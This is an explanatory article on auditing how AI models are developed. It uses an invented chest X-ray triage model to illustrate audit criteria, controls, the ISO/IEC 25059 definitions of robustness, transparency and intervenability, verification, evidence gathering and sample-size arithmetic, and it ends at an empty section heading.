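# Auditing How AI Models Are Developed: Robustness, Transparency, Intervenability and Verification

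## What is an audit of AI development?

An audit of AI development is an independent check of how an organization built an AI model. The auditor starts from stated requirements, gathers evidence of how the developers specified, trained, tested and released the model, and judges how fully their work met the requirements. These may cover, among other things, robustness, transparency, intervenability (whether people can step in soon enough to prevent harm) and verification.

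An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on its parameters, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts on example data. Even an expert learns fairly little from reading these numbers. Testing the finished model helps, but a test score doesn't show which data went into the model, whether anyone checked the training code, or whether the developers ran ten tests and published only the best one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that outsiders can rarely tell from what AI companies publish under what exact conditions an evaluation took place, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. An auditor of development therefore asks to see the developer's records of how the model was trained and tested.

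### An invented example: ranking chest X-rays

In a hypothetical example, a company develops a model that ranks chest X-rays by urgency and sells it to hospitals, where each radiology department operates it. The model scores each new scan, and the score determines the scan's place in the radiologists' queue.

The model can harm patients by making them wait, even though it makes no diagnosis and a radiologist still reads every scan. Suppose a hospital radiologist reads the top chest X-ray within ten minutes and the bottom one after six hours (both numbers are invented). A patient with a collapsed lung whose scan the model ranks near the bottom may then wait most of those six hours. The patient never chose the model and probably does not know it exists. The radiologist is badly placed to catch the mistake, because they don't see the scan until its turn comes. False alarms also cause delays,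 because every scan the model ranks too high pushes others back.

### Criteria, evidence and controls

Most of the vocabulary of auditing is older than AI. ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and comparing it with audit criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit criterion as a requirement that the evidence is compared against. It can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organization's own policy. For example, the X-ray company might have a policy that no unreviewed code goes into a training run. Without such a requirement, an auditor can form an impression of the company's habits but has nothing to judge them against.

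Audit evidence is any record, statement of fact or other information that is relevant to a criterion and can be verified. An engineer's statement that "we always review the code" is stronger evidence once the auditor has matched it with dated review records. The auditor compares the evidence with a criterion to reach a finding, which ISO classes as conformity or nonconformity.

A control is a step or safeguard that should prevent or catch a failure. It is easy to confuse with a criterion. At the X-ray company, the criterion is that no unreviewed code enters a training run, the control is the review by a second engineer, and the evidence is whatever trace the review leaves.

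### The stages of development

Development begins with requirements, where the company writes down what the model is for, which patients it covers and how well it must perform. Makers of medical devices call a device's purpose its intended use. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that the same algorithm can carry very different risks depending on whether it is used to identify cats or tumors. To build its dataset, the company then collects old scans from partner hospitals, removes the patients' names and pays radiologists to mark how urgent each scan was.

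During training, a computer goes through the images repeatedly, adjusting the model's parameters each time to reduce the model's errors. A run can last for days, and the software saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. An auditor treats each checkpoint as a different model, because one may rank collapsed lungs well when another does not. A company can test one checkpoint and ship another by accident.

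Many developers train a model in two steps. A long first run gives the model its general abilities, and further training, called post-training, fits it to its task. Companies that make chatbots first train on huge amounts of text, then use post-training to make the model answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. The X-ray company first trains on a large, mixed collection of medical images, then post-trains on the smaller set of scans that its radiologists marked.

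The next stage is evaluation, in which the company runs a chosen checkpoint on scans it kept out of training and compares the results with its requirements. Release is the decision by an authorized person to approve one checkpoint for use in hospitals, with instructions and limits. Operation is everything afterwards, including the hospital's daily use, error monitoring and the updates that start the cycle again.

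Real projects rarely follow this order. AI teams work in fast, repeated cycles, as Raji and colleagues note, whereas aerospace and medical-device makers still use slower methods that produce more documents. The X-ray team may find a fault during evaluation, go back for more data and retrain, say, four times in a month. The auditor then has to work out which records belong to which model.

### Process audits and product audits

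A process audit examines how developers made a model, while a product audit tests the resulting model or system. In a product audit of the X-ray model, an auditor could feed it scans of known urgency and count how many urgent ones the model places low in the queue. In a process audit, the auditor would check whether the company kept its test scans separate from its training scans, who approved the release, and what that person knew at the time.

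Testing a model and auditing how it was developed can each miss problems that the other would find. If test scans leaked into the training data, the model may score very well on the company's own test because it has already seen those scans, and an outsider who repeats the test will get the same score. A company can also follow all its procedures and still produce a model that fails on one hospital's older X-ray machine.

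Proposals for auditing AI tend to combine audits of the provider with audits of its systems. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024), governance audits cover a provider's procedures, accountability structures and quality management, while separate audits cover its models and the applications that use them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues compare how quickly the results of such audits become outdated. Tests of a model give the most direct evidence of what it can do, but they become outdated quickly because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Decision rights and escalation rules change less often, so audits of them stay accurate for longer. These claims are judgments, not measurements, though the reasoning is plausible.

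For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to examine the whole organization. They worry about what they call an abstraction error, in which someone evaluates one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the entire system. They add that a model can do harm without reaching the public, for instance through use inside the company. This second concern matters less for a model that only sorts X-rays, but the abstraction error applies to it in full, because the patient's wait depends on the queue software and hospital staffing as well as on the model's score.

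### Internal, customer and third-party audits

ISO distinguishes three types of audit by who conducts them. In a first-party, or internal, audit, an organization audits itself or hires someone to do it on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or other party with an interest in the organization audits it, as when a hospital inspects an X-ray company before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, an independent auditing organization or a public authority does the audit.

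Internal auditors can usually see more than external auditors, but they are harder to believe. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that external stakeholders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Internal audit departments try to protect their independence by reporting directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine.

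### Design and operating effectiveness

The X-ray company requires a second engineer to read and approve every change to the training code before any training run starts. This code review is important because a single wrong line could drop all the scans from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, and the run would still finish without an error message.

An auditor has to establish both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of such a control. *AS 2201*, the standard under which auditors in the United States examine companies' controls over financial reporting, defines both clearly. It is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees those auditors. A control's design is effective if the control would work when competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. Its operation is effective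 if such people do in fact carry it out as designed.

The review could be poorly designed. For example, engineers might be allowed to approve their own changes. Or the reviewer might see the code but not the configuration file that lists which scans to load, so that even a diligent reviewer could miss the portable-machine error.

Suppose the design is sound and the company started 40 training runs during the year. The auditor finds that 34 have an approval dated before the run started, four have one dated the day after, and two have none (all invented numbers). The control did not operate as designed in six of the 40 runs. It could still count as effective, because the PCAOB accepts that an effective control may not work every time. The auditor would want to know what changed in those six runs and whether the released model came from one of them. The auditor should also check the 34 earlier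 approvals, because a reviewer who approved 900 lines in half a minute (also invented) probably did not review them.

PCAOB also ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and reperformance, in which the auditor repeats the control. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Here, reperformance would mean having an expert on the audit team review a sample of the approved changes again. Gomez and colleagues apply the same pair of tests to frontier AI companies, and the distinction between the two isn't specific to financial audits.

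### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors also offer different levels of confidence. *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), describes two levels for companies' sustainability reports that also apply to other audits. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor expresses it as a positive opinion. Limited assurance is substantially lower. The auditor does less extensive work and states only whether anything came up that suggests a problem.

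For the X-ray company, a conclusion with reasonable assurance might read, "In our opinion, the company reviewed its training code as its policy requires, in all material respects." With limited assurance, it would read, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company did not do so." A hurried reader may miss the difference, but an auditor can reach the second conclusion after looking at rather little. The amount of assurance also varies. According to FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, limited assurance ranges from just above the point where it adds more than inconsequential confidence to just below reasonable assurance. The auditor's report therefore has to summarize the procedures, and a reader should look at that summary first.

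Accountants ordinarily reserve the word "audit" for work on financial statements that provides reasonable assurance, and the IAASB treats an audit as one kind of assurance among others. People who write about AI use the word much more loosely, so readers cannot tell from the title "audit" alone what level of assurance, if any, a document about an AI model provides. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible.

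### Audits and auditability

Auditability, as distinct from an audit itself, is whether an independent person could assess the system and the organization behind it. Verma and colleagues count documentation, access to logs and the ability to trace data and decisions among its conditions. They also distinguish it from explainability. An auditor can establish which data trained the X-ray model and who approved it even if nobody can explain why it gave a particular scan a low score.

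Being auditable is different from passing an audit. If the X-ray company deletes its training logs after 30 days (an invented number), no later audit can confirm that it did everything right, even if it did. A company with immaculate records may fail its audit because those records show what went wrong. Auditability also takes work in advance. Michael Power, a critic of how far auditing has spread, described the audit itself as "an active process of making things auditable".

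### Where the idea came from

The idea of a control comes from finance, where internal auditing has been a discipline since the 1930s. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors at first kept working by hand, auditing "around the computer", as Raji and colleagues recount. After the Equity Funding scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine the systems directly. The practice of documenting a design as it develops comes from safety engineering. American law requires makers of medical devices to keep a design history file, which records each stage of development and shows that they followed the prescribed steps. Aerospace engineers trace each part of a design back to the requirement behind it.

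Two papers in 2020 proposed to bring these practices to AI. In January, Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued that outside audits usually came after a system had already hurt people, and that outsiders could see only a model's outputs. They proposed internal audits during development, in five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), and illustrated them with two hypothetical clients, one that wanted a tool to screen for child abuse and one that wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. In April, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, addressed outsiders' lack of a good way to check developers' claims. They proposed independent auditors with privileged and secure access to private information. They formally recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund such audits, and acknowledged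 that the techniques did not yet exist. Miles Brundage was also the lead author of the 2026 proposal, and by then the idea covered a frontier developer's security, governance and internal use of its own models.

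## What do the four criteria mean?

An auditor can compare evidence with a requirement only if the auditor and the company agree on what the requirement means. Almost anyone will agree that a medical AI model should be robust and transparent, but they may mean different things by those words. *Quality model for AI systems* (2023) is a good starting point for defining robustness, transparency and intervenability. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly as standard ISO/IEC 25059, which extends an older model of software quality to AI. Verification is not one of its qualities, for reasons explained below.

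### The definitions in ISO/IEC 25059

The quality model lists broad characteristics, such as reliability and security, with narrower sub-characteristics under each. One part of the list covers product quality, meaning the quality of the system itself, and the other covers quality in use, meaning how well the system serves the people who use it.

ISO/IEC lists robustness under reliability and defines it as the extent to which an AI system "can maintain its level of functional correctness under any ...". Functional correctness means giving correct results with the precision needed. Transparency is the extent to which "appropriate information about the AI system is communicated to relevant stakeholders", and it is listed under usability for product quality and under satisfaction for quality in use. Intervenability is the extent to which an operator can intervene "in a timely manner to prevent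 harm or hazard".

ISO/IEC places intervenability under security, which is odd. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, an online overview of the standard, describes security as protecting data so that people and other systems have only the access they are authorized to have. A hospital that cannot switch off a bad ranking has a serious problem, but not one of data access. ISO/IEC probably chose security because the older software model had no heading for safety. The second edition of that model has one, according to ISO/IEC (2026), and also replaces usability with a characteristic called interaction capability.

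The second edition of the AI standard, ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems*, is still a draft, although voting on it has closed. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the European Committee for Standardization's version of the draft, keeps all three definitions word for word. It moves transparency to interaction capability but leaves intervenability under security, even though safety is now a separate heading in the same table. The 2023 text, which CEN-CENELEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024) adopted unchanged as a European standard, remains current until the new edition appears.

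### Robustness "under any circumstances"

Nobody can test a model under every possible circumstance. ISO/IEC lists some examples, including outside interference and inputs that are unseen, biased, invalid or adversarial (crafted to fool the model), but each of these categories is open-ended. The X-ray company might test scans from several types of machine, and a hospital might buy a different type next year. If the definition is read literally, a single failure would disprove a claim of full robustness, and no number of passed tests could prove it. The definition does mention a degree, so ISO/IEC presumably means a scale, but it is unclear how anyone would score a system across every possible circumstance.

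ISO/IEC's companion document, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), is more practical. It recommends measuring robustness under normal operating conditions, within a "bounded domain" that the developer describes by clearly defined attributes, and also testing with rare events and deliberate attacks. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), written at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, likewise calls for high performance under a wide range of conditions rather than "any".

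The word "maintain" is also a problem, because a model can maintain a poor level of performance. A model that catches only 50 of every 100 urgent scans, but does so on every machine in every hospital, literally meets the definition of complete robustness, even though no hospital should buy it. A requirement for robustness therefore needs a minimum level of correctness as well as a limit on how far the results may drop.

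### Transparency for different readers

ISO/IEC's definition of transparency depends on the words "appropriate" and "relevant", and mostly leaves others to decide what they cover. ISO/IEC mentions training data, benchmark results, logs and management practices as information that could be included. An auditor needs the logs, but a radiologist has little use for them and needs to know if the model does poorly on scans from portable machines. For this reason, Germany's data protection authorities recommend several levels of transparency, with different information for the people whose data a system uses, the organizations responsible for the data, and regulators (Datenschutzkonferenz, *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung*, 2025).

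ISO/IEC also explains transparency more broadly than it defines it. The definition is about giving people information, but the explanation adds that transparent systems record their internal processes, and that outsiders find it hard to inspect a system with low transparency. A company can inform people without keeping records, or the reverse. The X-ray company, for example, could write an excellent guide for radiologists but keep no logs. A usable audit criterion has to state whether it requires the guide, the logs or both.

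### Rival meanings of intervenability

Under ISO/IEC 25059, intervenability is about the operator's ability to intervene. A separate quality, user controllability, is how far users can "appropriately intervene" in time. At the hospital, a radiologist who moves a scan to the top of the queue is acting as a user. The radiology department is the operator, and it intervenes when its manager turns the ranking off and has the radiologists read scans in order of arrival. A hospital might have high user controllability but no intervenability, for instance if every radiologist can move single scans but nobody on the night shift has the password to turn off the ranking.

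ISO/IEC adds that the key to intervenability is being able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. An off switch alone may not do this. For example, if the queue goes blank when the manager turns the model off, the department has only moved from one unsafe state to another.

German data protection authorities use "intervenability" to mean something quite different. In a 2016 text quoted in *Data Protection by Process* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Rossi and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2019), it refers to the rights of data subjects, the people whom the data describe, to have their data corrected, blocked or erased, or to object to its use. The 2025 guidance from the Datenschutzkonferenz shifts the emphasis to the organization responsible for the data, which must be able to step in at any time from collection to deletion so that it can honor those rights, carry out regulators'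 orders and deal with data breaches.

Suppose a patient asks the X-ray company to erase an old scan from its training data. The company removed the patients' names, so it can find the scan only if someone kept a key linking scans to patients. If it can find and erase the scan, it has one of the abilities the German authorities want. That ability doesn't help another patient whose scan is near the bottom of tonight's queue.

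In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses "intervenability" only for temporary interventions, after which the system takes over again. One of his examples is the brake assistant in trucks, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the highway close in front. Some drivers therefore switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would pause the assistant and restart it automatically after a set time. Herrmann contrasts this with an emergency stop, which shuts the system down completely, and with reconfiguration, which changes it permanently.

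A working emergency stop can satisfy ISO/IEC's definition, so the same system could pass under that definition and fail under Herrmann's. Whether an emergency stop or a pause that ends by itself is safer depends on the fault. If the rankings go wrong only while an engineer recalibrates one X-ray machine, the pause is useful because nobody has to remember to end it. If the model itself is faulty, resuming automatically brings the danger back. Herrmann also writes mainly about users, so his concept is in some ways closer to ISO/IEC's user controllability. ISO/IEC's definition of intervenability fits best for an audit concerned with harm to patients, but the audit plan should state that definition explicitly.

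The draft second edition of the standard also uses "controller" differently from European data protection law. CEN defines a controller as an authorized human or other external agent that takes corrective action when a system's output is not as expected. In data protection law, the controller is the organization that decides why and how to process personal data. A hospital's lawyer and its software engineer could therefore discuss the controller's duties without realizing at first that they mean different things.

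### Verification and validation

Verification is an activity, unlike robustness, transparency and intervenability, which are properties a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Verifying a system means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets a specified requirement. The X-ray company can verify that the model handles scans from portable machines, that radiologists received the instructions, and that the manager's off switch works. As an audit criterion, verification means that the developer checked claims like these before release and kept the evidence. Without verification, a company may have good requirements but not know whether its model meets them.

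Validation means confirming that the system serves its intended use. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the requirements miss something. Suppose the company has verified that the X-ray model meets every requirement for scoring scans, but the hospital's queue software updates the order only once an hour. Patients with collapsed lungs may still wait almost an hour before the queue reflects their correct scores, which defeats the purpose of ranking scans by urgency.

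People use both words loosely. Levene and colleagues connect verification with a model's design and validation with evaluating the model before deployment. That is roughly compatible with the definitions above, but it separates the two by stage of development. Machine learning engineers use "validation" in a third sense. They often train several versions of a model, compare them on a "validation dataset" and keep the best one. ISO/IEC recommends testing the chosen model again on new data. A version picked for its score on one set of scans will tend to look better on that set than it really is. When an engineer at the X-ray company says "we validated the model", the auditor should ask whether the engineer means this comparison or a trial in a working hospital.

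### The NIST and EU lists

Other well-known lists of what makes AI trustworthy divide the subject differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names seven characteristics in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements in its 2019 ethics guidelines.

| Criterion | ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | NIST | EU expert group |
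|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Under reliability | Part of "valid and reliable" | "Technical robustness and safety" |
| Transparency | Under usability and satisfaction | "Accountable and transparent" | "Transparency" |
| Intervenability | Under security | No separate item, but human intervention comes up under "safe" | Closest to "human agency and oversight" |

None of the three lists includes verification as a property. NIST's wording for robustness is easier to work with than ISO/IEC's because it refers to a variety of circumstances rather than any circumstances. The EU group's idea of oversight is broader than intervenability, but Herrmann notes that the group accepts that human intervention in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. NIST and the EU group also list privacy and fairness. An audit limited to the four criteria could therefore fail to detect that a model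 ranks one group of patients too low, unless the robustness requirement calls for separate results for each group.

### Turning a criterion into a testable claim

Suppose the X-ray company's requirements include "the model shall be robust". An auditor cannot test this until the company specifies the system, the condition, the measure and the acceptance threshold. The numbers and version names in this example are invented.

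The company first defines the system as checkpoint 12, the software that prepares the images, and version 3.1 of the queue software.

The next part of the claim is the condition, which answers the question "robust to what?" The company chooses adult chest X-rays from four listed models of portable machine as its bounded domain. The claim does not cover scans of children or scans from any other kind of machine.

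As its measure, the company uses the percentage of urgent scans that the model places in the top tenth of the queue. ISO/IEC suggests that a panel of experts review the results of systems that replace expert judgment. To decide which scans are urgent, the company therefore recruits three radiologists who had no part in marking the training scans.

The acceptance threshold is the result that counts as a pass. The company requires at least 90%, and no more than five percentage points below the result on fixed machines. It writes this down before the test, because a team that has already seen 87% could easily argue that 85% was always good enough. ISO/IEC's guidance offers no thresholds, on the grounds that they vary with the system. Its planned replacement, *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, will contain quality measures, but a company will still have to decide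 what score is good enough on each.

The finished claim is that checkpoint 12 with queue software 3.1 places at least 90% of urgent scans in the top tenth of the queue on adult chest X-rays from the four listed portable machines, and that this result is no more than five percentage points below its result on fixed machines. An auditor can determine whether this is true. But the claim is much narrower than "robust", so a hospital that reads only "robustness verified" in a brochure will assume more than the company tested.

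The words "in a timely manner" in the definition of intervenability also need to be made measurable. ISO/IEC suggests measuring how long a control function takes and how many operations it needs. The company could claim, for example, that one person on the night shift can return the queue to order of arrival within two minutes and in no more than three steps.

### Conflicts between criteria

ISO/IEC warns in the 2023 standard of a possible trade-off between robustness, functional correctness and efficiency. For example, suppose a collapsed lung shows up as a thin line on sharp X-rays, but the line often disappears on the blurrier ones from portable machines. A developer can blur some of its training images so that the model learns to manage without the line. The model may then do better on portable X-rays but miss some small collapses that it used to catch on sharp ones.

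In an invented example, model A catches 96 of every 100 urgent scans from fixed machines but only 80 of every 100 from portable ones, while model B catches 93 and 90. Only model B meets the company's threshold. But if a share *p* of a hospital's urgent scans comes from portable machines, model A catches 96 − 16*p* of every 100 and model B catches 93 − 3*p*, so model A catches more urgent scans overall when *p* is below 3/13, or about 23%.

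A hospital with few portable machines might reasonably prefer model A on those figures, but the extra misses would affect patients too ill to move. The auditor can check whether the company knew of the trade-off, who made the choice, and whether the hospitals heard about it before they bought the model, but has no special authority to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

Transparency can conflict with privacy, since the fullest possible account of the training data would include the patients' scans. Datenschutzkonferenz acknowledges that its own protection goals partly conflict and asks for a balance between them. Intervenability also has drawbacks. Herrmann warns that people who are permanently suspicious of an AI system create extra work and make the overall results worse, while people who trust it too much miss dangerous errors. If a radiologist keeps moving correctly ranked scans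 down the queue, those patients wait longer even though the control works as the company designed it.

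## How does an auditor reach a finding?

AI auditors have not agreed on a procedure for reaching a finding. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) offers one of the more complete proposals, a "criterion audit" modeled on financial auditing. The auditor sets the scope and criteria, reviews the developer's documents and forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor then verifies the evidence, reaches a final opinion and publishes a report, and the system receives a certificate of the outcome. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, a company that has used this procedure since 2022 to audit hiring software under a New York City law. They know its practical difficulties, but they also acknowledge a business interest in audits becoming common.

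### Scope and criteria

To set the scope, the auditor learns how the system works and which parts of its development matter, for example from a questionnaire or staff interviews. At the X-ray company, the scope might be checkpoint 12, version 3.1 of the queue software and the year of development that led to them (all invented). The auditor also writes down what is out of scope, such as hospital staffing, so nobody later assumes the audit covered it.

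*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) suggests using a map of the development process. Its map has four phases: formalization (deciding what the system should do), data management, model management and deployment. The auditor marks the steps to examine, then picks the relevant questions from a checklist that the European Commission published for developers. The marked map also shows which steps the auditor left out.

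Lam and colleagues say a criterion has to be something the auditor can verify or observe, and clear enough to decide unambiguously whether the system meets it. The criteria should be public, and the system has to meet all of them. For the New York law they wrote 14 criteria: eight on the statistical analysis of bias, three on who is accountable for it and three on the company's risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistics. Lam and colleagues added the other six because they doubt that an analysis is reliable if nobody is accountable for it or has thought about the risks. The additions are sensible, but they mean that two auditors working under the same law could hold a company to different criteria.

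The auditor must then choose which controls to test, since no audit can cover them all. The PCAOB suggests that financial auditors ask "what could go wrong?" and test the controls that matter most in guarding against it. If two controls guard against the same failure, testing one may be enough. The PCAOB also recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a single transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and software as the staff. At the X-ray company, the auditor could follow one code change from the engineer who wrote it to the released checkpoint, asking the people at each step what they are supposed to do. A walkthrough takes little effort and can reveal that a step everyone describes doesn't exist.

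### The developer's documents and the preliminary opinion

The company next submits its evidence for each criterion. For the code review, this might be the written policy, a list of approvals and the names of the reviewers. The auditor can ask for more documents or interview people, and then forms a preliminary opinion on whether the evidence, if true, would satisfy the criterion. The auditor checks whether the evidence is true only after this, because there is little point in authenticating a list of approvals that covers only half the year.

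Under this procedure, which Lam and colleagues call indirect verification, the company runs its own tests and the auditor judges how well it ran them. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. Lam and colleagues prefer the indirect approach partly because it is cheaper when a company has many systems, and partly because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. The second reason seems weaker. An auditor who examines only what the company hands over will tend to miss whatever the company didn't think of, and Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

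Benbouzid and colleagues worry about the same blind spots. They suggest that developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough to use, so that the auditor can challenge each of its assumptions. They would also let auditors design their own tests when the developers' tests are poorly chosen, though this makes audits harder to compare.

Auditors who divide the work also need to talk to each other. Lam and colleagues give the example of hiring software that lists candidates over several pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. An auditor who finds this in the company's risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the bias statistics, which may need to account for it. Similarly, if radiologists rarely look past the first screen of the X-ray queue, the auditor who judges the "top tenth of the queue" measure needs to know how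 many scans fit on that screen.

### Four ways of gathering evidence

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: interviews, observation, inspection and reperformance. An auditor still needs all four, because each can reveal things the others miss. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, defines them and describes some of their weaknesses.

Interviews are weak evidence because people misremember, repeat the official policy or protect their colleagues. Asking more people doesn't necessarily help because, as the PCAOB warns, more evidence cannot make up for poor quality. But interviews help the auditor decide where to look. An engineer at the X-ray company might mention that the team skips the review for urgent fixes, which is unlikely to appear in any policy document.

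The auditor can sit beside a reviewer during a code review and see whether they open the configuration file that lists which scans to load. This is better than asking, but it covers only one moment, and the reviewer may be more careful than usual when watched.

Inspecting records lets the auditor look back over the whole year. A record's reliability depends on where it came from. The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable if the auditor obtains it directly, it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, or it is an original rather than a copy. The auditor should therefore export the approvals from the company's code repository, which stores every version of the code, instead of accepting a spreadsheet by email. The auditor should also find out who can edit the repository, because an approval date proves little if any engineer can change it.

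In reperformance, an expert on the audit team reviews the code a second time. This gives the best evidence of how good the original review was, but it is slow and cannot establish what happened at the time. If the expert finds no errors, the code was probably sound, but the auditor can tell only from the records whether anyone at the company read it before the run started.

Lam and colleagues also count it as verification when the auditor watches the company repeat a calculation during an interview. Under the PCAOB's definitions this is observation, because a company employee does the work and chooses the inputs.

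When evidence conflicts, the PCAOB expects the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict, and to consider what else it affects. For example, if the team leader says that a second engineer reviewed everything, but the repository has no approval for two training runs, the team leader may have been wrong about other things too.

### How many code changes to check

Suppose the X-ray company made 3,000 changes to its training code in a year, too many for the auditor to examine by hand. The auditor can draw a random sample, but first has to set a tolerable rate of unreviewed changes. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives 5% or less as an example of a reasonable rate when the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more when the auditor also has other evidence.

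The auditor draws 59 changes and finds that all of them had the required review. If 5% of all changes had lacked it, each draw would have had a 95% chance of landing on a reviewed change, and the chance of 59 in a row would have been

0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485.

If more than 5% had lacked the review, the chance would have been even smaller. The auditor therefore has 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the changes lacked the review. A sample of 58 would be slightly too small for that confidence level, because 0.95^58 is about 0.051, which is above 0.05.

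The standards organization ASTM (2023) has a standard practice for calculating this kind of upper limit from a sample without exceptions. The calculation above assumes a large number of changes. If the company had made only 200, a sample of 51 without exceptions would be enough, because each reviewed change the auditor draws noticeably raises the share of unreviewed changes among those left.

Now suppose that one of the 59 changes lacked the review. The auditor can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 8% lacked it. To support the 5% claim despite one exception, the sample has to grow to 93, since the chance of finding at most one exception in 93 draws, if 5% of changes lacked the review, is

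0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 ≈ 0.050,

which is just under 5% before rounding.

But this works only if the auditor planned to test 93 changes from the start. An auditor who tests 59, finds one exception and then tests another 34 has given the company two chances to pass. If 5% of changes lacked the review, the company would have a 4.85% chance of passing at the first attempt and a 2.63% chance of passing at the second. The total is about 7.5%, so the confidence is only 92.5%. To keep it at 95%, the auditor would have to test another 90 changes (149 in all) and find no more exceptions. GAO/PCIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001), which covers audits of US government agencies, requires auditors to consult a statistician about continuing to test a sample that has more exceptions than the plan allowed.

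The auditor also has to draw the sample from the right list. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. A list of completed reviews will never contain a change that skipped review, so an auditor looking for such changes should sample from the repository's list of all changes.

Finding an approval for all 59 sampled items doesn't show that the reviews were good, because a reviewer could have clicked "approve" each time without reading the code. PCAOB treats this as a separate kind of risk, because an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognize a problem. A missing review also doesn't mean that the code was wrong.

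Sampling is also a poor way to find a single mistake. If just one of the 3,000 changes drops all the scans from portable machines, a sample of 59 has about a 2% chance of including it. The auditor can improve the odds by picking risky changes, such as those to the code that loads the images. However, the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the rest.

For code reviews, checking every change for an approval may be better than checking a sample. PCAOB suggests testing every item when the auditor can automate the test, and a short program could check all 3,000 changes for an approval dated before the run. The auditor can then use the experts' time to reread a sample of the changes.

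### Writing the finding

Auditors often write up a problem in five parts: the criterion, the condition they found, its cause, its effect and a recommendation. The example below uses the earlier case in which six of the X-ray company's 40 training runs began without approval. All the details are invented.

| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The company's policy requires a second engineer to approve every change to the training code before a training run starts. |
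| Condition | Six of the year's 40 training runs started without this approval. Four received it the next day and two never did. |
| Cause | The training software can start a run without an approval. All six runs started on a weekend, when no second engineer was on duty. |
| Effect | One of the two runs that never received an approval produced checkpoint 12, which hospitals now use. The company released it without knowing whether anyone had checked the code. An expert on the audit team has since read the changes and found no errors. |
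| Recommendation | Change the training software so that it cannot start a run without a recorded approval, and put a second engineer on duty at weekends. |

The condition in this finding comes from inspecting the repository, and the cause from interviews and from watching someone start a run without an approval. The last sentence of the effect comes from reperformance.

The cause matters because it determines what the company should fix. Without it, the company might just email everyone about the importance of code review, and approvals would be missed again the next weekend. The effect is the easiest part to exaggerate. The auditor has no evidence that the missing approvals delayed any patient's scan, and should not suggest that they did.

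### The final opinion, the report and the follow-up

In forming the final opinion, the auditor considers whether the evidence turned out to be true. A few exceptions would be acceptable, but six of the 40 runs is 15%, well above the example rates of 5% and 10%. The auditor would have trouble defending the conclusion that the code review worked.

Lam and colleagues want the public report to include, at a minimum, whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. It can also describe the scope, the level of assurance and the work the auditor did. Before publication, the company may check the full report for factual errors and important omissions.

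Readers may still not know what the outcome means. Financial auditors have four standard types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which the auditor gives no opinion and explains why. Lam and colleagues say that AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent. Under the New York law, a company complies if it has had an audit within the past year and publishes a summary of the results, even if it didn't pass. Lam and colleagues also warn about opinion shopping, where a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its system. Since little prevents auditors from making their audits easy, strict auditors may lose business.

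Lam and colleagues end their procedure with the certificate, but Benbouzid and colleagues also include a follow-up. The auditor sets a date for the next audit or names an event that will trigger it, such as the system's use in a new setting or a growing number of complaints. The auditor also makes sure that the company acts on the recommendations before then. At the X-ray company, the auditor could come back after three months and ask an engineer to try to start a training run without approval.

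### Trials on real systems

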